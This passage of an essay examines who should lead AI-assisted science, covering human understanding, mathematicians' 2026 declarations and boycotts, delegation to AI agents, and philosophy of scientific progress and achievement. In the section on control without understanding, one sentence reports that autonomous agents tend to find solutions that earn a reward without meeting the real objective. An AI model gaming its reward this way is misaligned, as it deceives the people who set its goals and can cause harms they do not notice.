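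They divide understanding into three dimensions. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, its methods and its limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it. *Capability retention* is the continued ability to do the work without the AI system. They expect comprehension to survive heavy use of AI in many cases and worry more about the other two. A biologist might follow an AI system's explanation of a drug, yet be unable to spot a flaw in it or to repeat the work if the company that provides the system withdrew it.

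Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why understanding matters. The *intrinsic* reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The *instrumental* reason is that it lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the machines it relies on. The third reason, *collective self-determination*, is that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

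The instrumental reason would weaken if AI were reliably aligned, meaning that its aims matched human ones and people could confirm this independently. People would then have less need to check the AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept this but say that the other two reasons would remain just as strong.

This concession may weaken their case more than they acknowledge. They demand understanding for the intrinsic and instrumental reasons, and human direction for the sake of self-determination. If AI were trustworthy, the demand for understanding would rest mostly on understanding's intrinsic value, and it is harder to ask a patient to wait for that than for safety. They could reply that self-determination requires understanding too, but it is unclear how much, since a town can reject a dam even if no one there can solve the equations for the flow of water.

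If an AI system taught its discoveries well enough, people might understand all of the research without leading any of it. Cohn (2026) gives a partial reply to this concern in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He thinks nobody can reach a deep understanding passively, even with a personal tutor, because people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that the differences eventually become constant for any fixed power. He never proved the theorem, but when he later learned about difference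 sequences, he understood them much better for having played with them.

The example supports people doing mathematics more than it supports their leading it. More than 200 years earlier, Euler had settled the case that Gowers was working on, and Gowers learned no less because of that. People could likewise gain understanding by reworking what machines have found. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this, writing that people can acquire genuine understanding with AI's help. So the value of understanding is a reason to keep a community that works through results and can dispute them, but that community doesn't have to find them first. The case for people leading research rests more on who sets its direction.

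### What a team could delegate

Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a two-part test. The first part allows people to hand a task to AI only if scientists as a community could still explain, defend and challenge the results on their own, and would not lose the skills to do so. The second requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

Suppose a team wants to find out why ripasudil helps retinal cells clear waste, which Robin's work only partly explained. The test would divide the project roughly as follows.

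| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Search the literature and propose hypotheses | A named researcher chooses one for stated reasons, within priorities set by patients, funders and others affected |
| Method | Suggest methods and criticise the team's choice | The team adopts a method only once it understands it well enough to judge whether it fits |
| Experiments and analysis | Carry out steps that contribute little to understanding | The team does, or can do, the steps on which understanding depends |
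| Checking | Rerun analyses and fix routine errors | The team works out the cause of any error that changes the result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | A named author makes the final judgement and answers for it |
| Writing | Polish and expand an argument the authors have worked out | The authors develop the argument and can defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references; attempt replications | A named reviewer evaluates the central argument |

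Experiments and analysis are the hardest phase to divide between people and AI, because it is not always obvious which tasks give researchers their understanding. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI find and screen papers for a systematic review, since the understanding comes from the synthesis, but they would not let it replace an ethnographer, whose relationship with the people she studies is her method. In the ripasudil project, a robot could probably feed the cells without reducing anyone's understanding. But sorting the cells in the data involves judgement calls, so somebody on the team should be able to do it.

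Advocates of human-led research permit the most delegation in checking, but only if the researchers already understand the work. An AI system could rerun the two analyses that put ripasudil's effect at 7.5 and 1.75 times the control level. If it flagged one as wrong, the team would still have to understand why before publishing the other.

The rules are stricter for a doctoral student. She would choose questions, run experiments and diagnose errors without AI until she was competent at all three, even if AI did them better. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learning a new programming library understood it less well and debugged worse when they had AI assistance, without saving significant time. Their worry about skills therefore applies even if AI makes no mistakes.

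They also recognise that many rules of this kind cannot be enforced, since nobody can see whether a scientist interpreted her data before asking a model. They prefer to test understanding where institutions already do, in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, because whether a scientist used AI matters less if she can explain and defend the work without it.

Their own paper shows how much this allows. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Claude later suggested the wording of the two-part test and the definition of understanding, and drafted several passages from points she and Mohseni supplied. This is consistent with their recommendations if they can defend the result. Readers must rely on their account of how they worked, but can question them about the argument.

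### Labels for results that nobody understands yet

The test helps researchers understand their own work, but it cannot slow a company that produces results faster than anyone can read them. To address this problem, Heidari and Mohseni propose the labels "verified" and "understood", and four rules for managing the gap between them. The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how the rules would work.

- **Labelling.** A paper reporting the AI-assisted proof would state whether any human can explain why the result holds.
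- **Dependence.** Many theorems assume the hypothesis. Anyone who now used the proof to drop that assumption would have to say that the argument relies on a result nobody fully understands.
- **Building understanding.** Funders would pay for work such as Michael Rubinstein's account of the proof, and universities would credit it as research.
- **Priority.** This work would go first to findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people decide to pursue. The Riemann hypothesis qualifies because so much depends on it.

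Two other results that Levent Alpöge obtained with AI show why the labels are useful. Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on the *Guardian*, reports a comparison of the two by Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney. Mathematicians soon understood the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, the system made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, but gave no indication of how it had done so. Both results count as successes for AI, but people learned much more from the Jacobian one.

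The labels are less useful for measuring how a whole field is doing. Heidari and Mohseni warn that if AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, the share of verified findings that people understand will fall. But that share can fall while understanding grows. If mathematicians go from understanding 900 of 1,000 new results a year to 1,200 of 10,000, the share drops from 90 to 12 per cent, even though they understand 300 more results each year. A better warning sign would be a drop in the number of people who can explain and challenge results, since the principle is meant to protect that ability.

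If clinical trials show that a treatment works, the framework lets doctors use it before it is labeled "understood," while researchers look for the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni make a separate exception for cases where the research itself should skip understanding, for example by leaving both experiments and interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. The exception applies only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives approve it democratically, researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. Even then, people keep control of the aims throughout.

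Requiring democratic approval could be difficult in an emergency. During an epidemic, a legislature might take longer to vote than an AI system took to design the vaccine. Governments would probably have to decide in advance which emergencies qualify, but powers granted in advance are easier to use beyond their original purpose.

### How mathematicians used the idea in 2026

Long before these systems existed, mathematicians argued that proof is more for human understanding than for certifying theorems. Heidari and Mohseni trace this view to *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the American mathematician William Thurston. On this view, much of the work remains after a computer confirms that a theorem is true.

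The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar view to the whole profession. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University. A working group of sixteen published it on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician in the working group, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) complains that industry publicity distorts that goal.

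The working group names five values and sees AI as a threat to each:

- Proofs give certainty and explain why their conclusions are true. AI can produce convincing arguments that are wrong, and a formal version can mistranslate the original claim.
- Identifiable authors take credit and responsibility for results. Models often reproduce people's ideas without citing them.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Researchers who lack access to the companies' tools, or refuse to use them, may now be at a disadvantage.
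- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Companies announce results in press releases before that judgement can take place.
- The community develops expert understanding and chooses its own direction. Commercial involvement may favour questions because machines can answer them.

The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, trace the sources of ideas and take full responsibility for correctness, but not to give up AI. It also asks them to consider whether protecting these values is worth a delay in results. Mathematical organisations could require a person to describe the central argument in any machine-made proof, which comes close to Heidari and Mohseni's test of understanding.

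Twenty-five Fields medallists expressed more alarm in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, 2026), published on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies, they say, treat the solution itself as the goal. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, and that machine-made ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people willingly develop them.

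Bryna Kra, a member of the Leiden working group, says the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos. She points out that companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Proofs written by people can also be hard to understand. Cohn discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but says it has had little of the impact he would hope for because other mathematicians have not been able to absorb it.

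Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. He objects to making conceptual understanding the primary goal and problem-solving only a means to it. Some mathematicians want to understand in order to solve problems and others do the reverse, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. His objection is a problem for anyone who treats understanding as every mathematician's goal, but less so for Heidari and Mohseni, who call understanding one indispensable aim of science as an institution and leave individuals free to have other motives.

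The Association for Human Mathematics, which announced itself on 12 September, went further than either text. According to its *Members* page, everyone who joins commits not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models. A third commitment, to do research without AI, is optional. The association had 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of whom had also made the third commitment, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

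Two days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, the association urged all mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes the association describing the release as a demonstration of power, not scholarship.

The three groups share a complaint but ask for different things. The Leiden working group gives detailed rules under which people can keep using AI and even collaborate with companies. The medallists want mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently, but propose no specific rules. The association wants people to withdraw their labour, and understanding is not its members' only reason. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* also mentions the environment, job security and the wish to keep mathematics a rewarding human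 activity.

Heidari and Mohseni oppose blanket bans on AI, which they think would rule out legitimate uses and lead people to hide others, so their principle does not by itself support a boycott. They approve of companies that release results openly with machine-checkable proofs and fund efforts to understand them, and disapprove of releases that come faster than the community can examine them. By that standard, OpenAI's October release of 722 papers was partly good, since nearly half had computer-checked proofs, but it contained too many papers for the community to keep up with.

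A boycott also seems unlikely to stop AI systems from producing results, because the companies already have the models and the lists of problems. But the members who do research without AI may help the profession keep that ability. If most of the profession comes to depend on a few companies' systems, several hundred people who still find proofs without them would be valuable to everyone else. They would also be free to study machine-made proofs and explain them in their own words.

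### Could AI join the community?

If understanding can be collective, the collective may not have to be human. An AI system that can generate, explain and criticise claims does much of what a scientist does. If it counted as a member, the community would already understand many of the results that worry mathematicians.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that counting an AI system as a member of the scientific community would not help. In their view, science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when people have it. If an AI system understood the world but no human did, people would have control without understanding, whether or not the system counted as a member. And a system that could not pass on its understanding would not be sharing it with the community in the sense they require.

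This reply works as long as the purpose of science is to serve people. Someone who thinks the universe is worth understanding whoever does it will think Heidari and Mohseni assumed the answer by putting "human" in the definition. Self-determination gives them a better reply. People who must live with a decision need to be able to contest it, and an AI system's understanding does not give them that ability. But this is a much stronger argument for human understanding of results that affect people's lives than for human understanding of, say, Hadamard matrices. Heidari and Mohseni also don't address whether AI systems might one day have ends of their own that science should serve.

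Heidari and Mohseni are more flexible about responsibility. Communities decide who can be a member and who can be held to account, and they have changed both decisions before. Today's AI systems do not answer to professional norms, have no reputation to lose and cannot face the sanctions that a scientist would. Heidari and Mohseni think that if future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them membership, and the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of research with them. The Leiden working group, however, says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems.

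### Has science always lost understanding?

Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. If science has coped with these losses, it might cope with AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point against the medallists. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs as they have interpreted human ones.

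Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding is a matter of degree and that nobody has ever had all of it, but they see AI as different from earlier changes in research in two ways. First, when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists, whom anyone could question, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding it. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, but AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would reveal its mistakes.

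The four-colour theorem is a good test because Appel and Haken's proof, which used a computer to go through the cases, was already too long to check by hand. A person can still follow its plan. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a finite list of arrangements of regions and showed that a smallest such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that it cannot contain any of them, because a map that did could be shrunk to a smaller one that still needed five colours. So no map needs five colours.

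People could therefore no longer survey every case, but they still understood why checking the cases was enough. This supports Heidari and Mohseni's view that mathematicians can accept a computer's work without giving up understanding, as long as someone knows what the work is for.

Some of the proofs of 2026 pass this test, at least in part. Alpöge knew which step of Stepanov's method he was replacing, so he understood at least part of the plan for the Riemann proof, though not how all of Claude's argument worked. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows an approach that people had developed. The progress on Hadamard matrices fails the test most clearly, because it came without any plan that a person could recognise.

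Nguyen is right that a proof too long for any one person is nothing new, and the Jacobian counterexample shows that mathematicians can absorb some machine results quickly. But the classification of the finite simple groups supports Heidari and Mohseni's argument as much as his, because each part of that proof had human authors who could explain it to the others. He expects groups of people to do the same for AI's proofs, but that requires enough people with the skill and the time, and the medallists fear that the volume of results will destroy both.

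### Does the Leiden Declaration protect credit or understanding?

Some critics suspect that mathematicians are really defending themselves. Revue21's *Maths et IA* sees wounded pride in their protests, but not only that. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists that AI companies do not put understanding first, but he argues that mathematicians don't either, and that they have nurtured students and ideas with less care than they claim.

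The Leiden Declaration is particularly open to this criticism because it explicitly defends credit. It calls for stronger legal protection for authors and no use of their work as training data without consent. Its rule on authorship also fits some of 2026's results badly. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture during a routine evaluation, the staff who ran the evaluation did very little of the mathematics, so giving people all the credit would be misleading. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, supports the text but quotes a website on Erdős's problems that describes another case more accurately. The website credits GPT-5.4 Pro with solving the problem and names the person who prompted it.

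Keeping responsibility with people is much easier to justify. If a proof turns out to be wrong, someone has to explain the mistake and withdraw the paper, and a model would face no consequences for doing so. A journal could require a human to answer for every paper and still say plainly that a machine found the proof. The Declaration's rule on disclosing tools already covers part of this.

Most of its other recommendations do more than protect credit. Tracing an idea to its source rewards the person who had it, but it also helps readers understand where a proof came from. Mathematicians gain little personally from accepting delays, and rules on openness and readable arguments help anyone who wants to use a theorem. There is also a practical need, since Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. So the criticism succeeds against the rule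 that all credit must go to humans, but it does little to weaken the case for understanding and responsibility.

The Declaration's defence of autonomy needs more argument. The working group wants mathematicians to keep shaping the direction of their own research, and worries that companies will do so instead. But Heidari and Mohseni would leave the goals of research to stakeholders. Mathematicians could answer that outsiders often do not know which question would help them. Cohn makes this point, but he concludes that mathematicians working alone are also unlikely to give the rest of the world what it needs. He says this is why applied mathematics so often requires mathematicians and outsiders to work together.

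## The case for automating discovery and governing its aims

Some scientists and AI developers think the purpose of research is to produce knowledge and relieve suffering. The people who need it most are usually not researchers. A patient with scarred lungs, for example, wants a drug that works and is unlikely to mind whether a chemist or a machine found it. These scientists and developers would therefore let machines do the parts of research they do best, even if that comes to include most of the discoveries. People would set the aims and decide how to use the results.

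Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegation requires both human direction and human understanding. This view keeps the requirement for direction but relaxes the one for understanding, so scientists could hand over a task even if they lost the skill to do it themselves, provided the results were reliable.

### Why supporters want machines to make the discoveries

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that the central problem is no longer whether machines can automate individual parts of science. He points to the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. King, who helped build the robot scientist Adam, also warns that automated science could concentrate scientific power, automate error and connect a machine's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Anyone who shares his ambition therefore needs to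 explain who will govern the machines.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) makes the humanitarian case. OpenAI argues that progress is getting harder to sustain. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and each generation of scientists has to learn more before it reaches the frontier. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years on average from the discovery of a biological target to approval in the United States, and the wait harms patients. OpenAI concludes that faster progress "will save lives and improve them".

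OpenAI, which sells the tools it recommends, describes AI as a partner for researchers, not a replacement. That modest description partly reflects what its models could do at the time. In the same document, OpenAI writes that current models can't invent an entirely new kind of mathematics, as Newton did with calculus, but it doesn't say who should lead research if a later model could.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, divide the work more explicitly. They borrow Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", everything people could reach by extending or recombining what they already know. They think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers fall within it, and that AI can explore it on a scale no human group could match. In one demonstration, researchers used Denario, a system that some of the group developed, to look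 for the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of "ghosts", defects that make a theory unstable, and Denario identified the symmetries on its own.

People would then have the rarer jobs of creating new ways of thinking about a field, noticing when nobody has asked the important question, deciding which possibilities matter and taking responsibility for the direction of research. Jimenez and colleagues give people the conceptual leaps because they believe people are better at them, and a more capable AI system could prove them wrong. That wouldn't remove the reason for keeping people responsible, because greater skill doesn't make a machine answerable to anyone.

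Jimenez and colleagues call understanding nature the central aim of science, and they worry about researchers who generate papers without understanding them. So they disagree with Heidari and Mohseni more about who should do the exploring than about what science is for. A stricter version of the case for automation would value understanding only for its uses. Neither OpenAI nor Jimenez and colleagues go that far, but that version is the simplest, and scientists sometimes seem to act on it.

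AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, reports that AlphaFold has been cited nearly 50,000 times and points out that no ethics panel asked whether people should keep the task for themselves. It concludes that scientists "valued the result, not the process". They did protest when DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a later version, but their complaint was that they couldn't reproduce the work. However, biologists usually want a protein's shape as a step towards something else. A biologist can let a machine predict the shape and still want to find out herself what the protein does, so her use of AlphaFold doesn't show that she would hand over the whole inquiry.

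### Scientists as principals

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, describe the scientist's remaining role as that of a *principal*, someone on whose behalf others act. The scientist would underwrite the actions of AI delegates, much as an insurer accepts the risk of another person's venture.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents a research system called SCION, describes people's role in more detail. They would choose the objectives and the range of options to search, set limits on risks such as toxicity, and step in when the agents' parallel lines of work need interpretation or a change of direction. They would no longer be the "glue code" that holds a project together. *AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science* (2026) divides the work similarly. People pose the questions,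 set the constraints and interpret the outcomes, while some of the agents check the others' code and reasoning.

Suppose a parasitologist wants a treatment for a neglected tropical disease. She could ask AI agents for a pill that costs less than a dollar and is safe in pregnancy, rule out experiments on primates, and set a budget. The agents would propose compounds and book time in an automated laboratory. If they wasted the budget because she had specified the task badly, a record of each decision should show that the mistake was hers. Tomašev and colleagues think that existing liability rules could handle most such cases, as long as it is clear which person or AI system did what, and why.

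Non-scientists could also direct research in this way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents seeking the highest financial return may favour the diseases of rich countries, as medical funding has often done. A charity with no expertise in chemistry could redirect these agents by promising to pay for any validated treatment for the parasite.

This arrangement works best when the principal can judge the results without judging the reasoning. An investor can hire a fund manager without knowing how to pick shares, because the returns are easy to measure. The parasitologist can likewise see whether patients recover. Someone who commissions a theory of ageing has no result that is as simple to check.

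Tomašev and colleagues themselves see weaknesses in the model. Human institutions allocate laboratories and carry legal liability, so researchers must be able to understand and audit the reasons behind an AI system's plans. Today's experts developed that ability by working on hard problems. If delegates take over those problems, it is unclear how the next generation of principals will develop it. A science built on delegation would therefore still need much of the training that Heidari and Mohseni want to protect. It would also need principals who direct their delegates instead of approving whatever they propose.

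### What a two-year delay would cost

People may die waiting for human-led research. In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and insisting on human-led research delays the cure by two years. If the cure would have saved everyone from the day it arrived, the delay leads to a million deaths. On this argument, individuals are free to pursue understanding for its own sake, but funders should not pay for slower science.

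Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the drug once it had passed its trials, even if no one could yet explain how it worked, as doctors have done with anaesthesia and lithium. How many of the million lives this would save depends on what caused the delay. One possible breakdown, also invented, follows.

| Cause of the delay | Time | Deaths | Does the delay remain if doctors may use a treatment before anyone can explain it? |
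|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how the drug acts before testing it on patients | 15 months | 625,000 | No |
| Trainees doing analyses that AI could do faster | 6 months | 250,000 | Yes |
| Researchers learning enough about the AI system's proposals to choose between them | 3 months | 125,000 | Yes |

In this version, allowing treatment before explanation prevents 625,000 of the deaths. The other 375,000 result from how people do the research. The six months could shrink too, because a profession can keep its skills without using them on every project. Trainees could learn on less urgent diseases, or repeat an analysis by hand while the AI system's version goes ahead. The last three months are harder to remove, except in the emergencies that Heidari and Mohseni exempt, because someone who approves a plan without taking the time to understand it is not really leading the research.

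The calculation holds only if a drug found sooner reaches patients sooner, which Tomašev and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Trial volunteers are scarce, and treatments for chronic diseases need years of monitoring that no AI system can shorten. The cost of developing an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design, and one estimate they cite is $2.6 billion. If hospitals can test only ten drugs a year, finding 100 candidates instead of 20 makes the queue for testing longer. Three months of human deliberation might then cause no additional deaths, because the drug would have spent that time waiting anyway.

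Automation could still help by choosing which ten drugs to test. If one in ten works when people choose and two in ten when a machine does, the machine doubles the number of cures without speeding up any of them. Human-led research could get most of this benefit, since Heidari and Mohseni allow AI to propose and rank candidates. It would lose the benefit only when researchers overruled the ranking and chose worse candidates.

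Even without any delay, the two views would conflict over how to spend money. Heidari and Mohseni concede that funders cannot spend the same money on both explaining a treatment that already works and finding a new one. Suppose ten million people take an unexplained drug, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden late effect that would kill one in a hundred of them. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so an explanation that halved it would save 500 lives on average. A funder whose sole aim is to save lives should pay for the explanation only if the same money would save fewer than 500 people elsewhere.

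Heidari and Mohseni would say that this sum leaves out self-determination. They add that, in extreme cases, human survival requires that people can rebuild or replace the systems they depend on. That is a good reason to keep those abilities somewhere in society, but it doesn't show that scientists should explain this drug before looking for the next one.

### Knowledge or understanding as the measure of progress

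Philosophers disagree about whether an unexplained result counts as scientific progress. Heidari and Mohseni contrast two accounts. Alexander Bird holds in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress* (2016) that it progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

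If an AI system identified 5,000 compounds that kill a dangerous bacterium, and laboratories confirmed every one, each would count as progress on Bird's account. Heidari and Mohseni, who follow Dellsén, would call the list *potential* progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. Dellsén's definition leaves some room for argument because it includes prediction as well as explanation. A chemist could use the system to predict whether the next compound will work, but if she only passes on its answer, it is doubtful that she has grasped how to predict anything.

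Bird's account has a difficulty too. Knowledge normally belongs to someone, and nobody may know the principles that an AI system has learned. Zakharova takes up this problem in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), using AlphaFold as the example. Three claims seem plausible but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established scientific principles.
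- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque to humans.

Zakharova rejects the third claim, drawing on Bird's idea that scientific knowledge is irreducibly social, meaning that science as a whole can have knowledge that no individual has. On this account, the principles inside AlphaFold count as scientific knowledge even though people cannot see them, because AlphaFold's predictions are trustworthy and scientists have made them part of their shared work.

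If Zakharova is right, machines could keep science progressing in Bird's sense after people had stopped understanding it. But this wouldn't settle what to fund. Someone could accept Bird's definition and still think understanding is worth funding, or accept Dellsén's and still prefer funding a cure to funding progress. The choice matters more in pure mathematics, where many results have no practical use. A verified answer about Hadamard matrices, for example, doesn't cure a disease. If no one can explain the answer and no other results depend on it, a supporter of automation has to say what people gain from having it in an archive.

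### Relying on experts and relying on machines

Scientists already depend on much that they do not understand. A geneticist may use a statistician's method without being able to derive it, while the statistician takes the gene sequences on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which Heidari and Mohseni cite as one source of the objection that relying on AI may be nothing new.

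Trust may make this acceptable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that philosophers who study scientific collaboration largely agree that it requires trust, and that only agents who can answer for their actions can trust one another. This is a problem when an inherently opaque AI system does part of the work, because no person understands everything the system has learned and can vouch for it.

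Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that the problem is new and offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Scientists need convincing empirical evidence that AlphaFold2 is reliable for their purpose, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly. Biologists can get such evidence by comparing its predictions with protein shapes found by experiment. They do not have to trust AlphaFold2 itself or know what it learned.

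Heidari and Mohseni reply that relying on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community still understands the work. The expert's colleagues can question her, dispute her conclusions and hold her to account. If no human understands what an AI system has produced, the community's understanding has a gap, however reliable the system is. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they want science to provide understanding as well.

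The two sides partly answer different questions. Ortmann asks when scientists may rely on a result, whereas Heidari and Mohseni ask whether the result serves the purpose of science. Ortmann's account also keeps some human accountability, because colleagues can question the people who tested the system.

But those people may have no answer about a case their tests didn't cover. If a geneticist mentions that many of her subjects are twins, a statistician can immediately say that the method needs changing, because it assumed unrelated people. The testers of an opaque system might only be able to say that they never tried it on anything similar. A scientist could ask the system itself, since Tomašev and colleagues point out that language models can explain their reasoning in ordinary language. But a fluent explanation is not evidence that the system will be right in the new case, and no one is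 accountable for the explanation if it is wrong.

Ortmann's standard is also easier to meet for AlphaFold2 than for a system that runs whole research projects. Laboratories can check the protein shapes AlphaFold2 predicts, but they have no similar way to check whether a system chose the most promising line of research or read an ambiguous result correctly. Researchers could compare the system's choices with what happened later, but by then its developers might have replaced it with a newer model.

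### Control without understanding

In *After science*, a 2025 essay in *Science*, Evans and Duede describe where this dependence could lead. They think people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it, and that control sometimes appears possible with no understanding at all. In the past, curiosity led people to understand nature better, which often gave them more control. Now entire areas of science may give people more control without the same gain in understanding.

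Supporters of automation can accept this more easily for some technologies than for others. It is fairly easy to say what people want from a drug, and trials measure the benefit and many of the harms. If an AI system designed a soil microbe that raised wheat yields by a third, and nobody knew how it worked, farmers would get the extra wheat they asked for. But a government deciding whether to allow the microbe nationwide would also want to know how it might affect rivers, insects and future harvests, and field trials measure only the effects that someone thought to test for. Tomašev and colleagues observe that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding solutions that earn a reward without meeting the real objective. People who do not understand a solution may not notice when this happens.

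So to govern the aims of research, people need to understand at least the results that could do large or irreversible damage. Heidari and Mohseni would also prioritize explaining these results. A supporter of automation could agree with them about the microbe and still see no need to explain a harmless new dye.

Evans and Duede also worry that if research stops giving people understanding, they may become less curious about it and less involved. Yet developers have explicitly built curiosity into only a few scientific algorithms, so science would have to rely on human curiosity more than before. Losing that curiosity would be a particular problem for Jimenez and colleagues' division of labour, which leaves people to notice the questions nobody has asked, because scientists who had lost interest in a field would probably be bad at noticing them.

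Evans and Duede present this loss of curiosity as a possibility, and the opposite could also happen. If a drug worked and no one knew why, some scientists would want to find out. Jimenez and colleagues share the worry that people will lose abilities they no longer use, and want institutions to reward understanding and originality over the number of papers.

A supporter of automation could also accept the loss in some fields. If machines took over the search for battery materials and chemists lost interest in it, everyone would still have the batteries. The same loss in every field at once would be much harder to accept, because the people choosing the aims of research would then know their options only from the machines' descriptions.

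## The case for taking part even when machines do it better

Chemists who let machines search for battery materials would lose the search itself, which may be why they became chemists. Some people think that is a serious loss even if the machines search better and explain what they find. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) distinguishes doing science from producing it, and observes that people who talk about accelerating science almost always mean its products. C. T. Bergstrom and J. Bak-Coleman, quoted on The Bullshit Machines, a website about language models, similarly write that a scientist who hands a task to an AI tool tacitly admits that the task isn't worth doing herself. She may save time, but she gives up a chance to think, talk with colleagues and have new ideas.

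Those chances matter partly because they lead to better research later. If machines did the later research too, that reason would disappear. Anyone who still wanted people to take part would then have to show that research is worth doing for its own sake. Philosophers who write about achievement have tried to explain how an activity could have that kind of value.

### What makes something an achievement

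Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*, which defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. An acorn growing into an oak is a process with a product, but nobody achieves anything. Learning to drive counts, but everyday driving is too easy. Winning the lottery does not count because, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains, the winner bought the ticket and beat enormous odds, but no competence of hers produced the win. Bradford allows for some luck, as in the development of penicillin, if the person was competent enough to deserve the credit.

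An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worth nothing. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet climbing it is a great achievement, and reaching the summit by helicopter is hardly one. Bradford finds the essential value in the process. She thinks a good life consists in exercising capacities characteristic of human beings. Difficult work exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. A valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, makes the achievement more valuable.

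Competence is the harder condition to judge in AI-assisted research. In Bradford's view, roughly, a person causes a product competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause it (von Kriegstein, 2016, *Review of Gwen Bradford*). Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot requires more such beliefs than tying a shoe. Levent Alpöge was surely competent in devising the plan for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Whether he competently caused the whole proof depends on how much of the chain a mathematician has to grasp, and the theory sets no exact threshold.

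### The achievement gap

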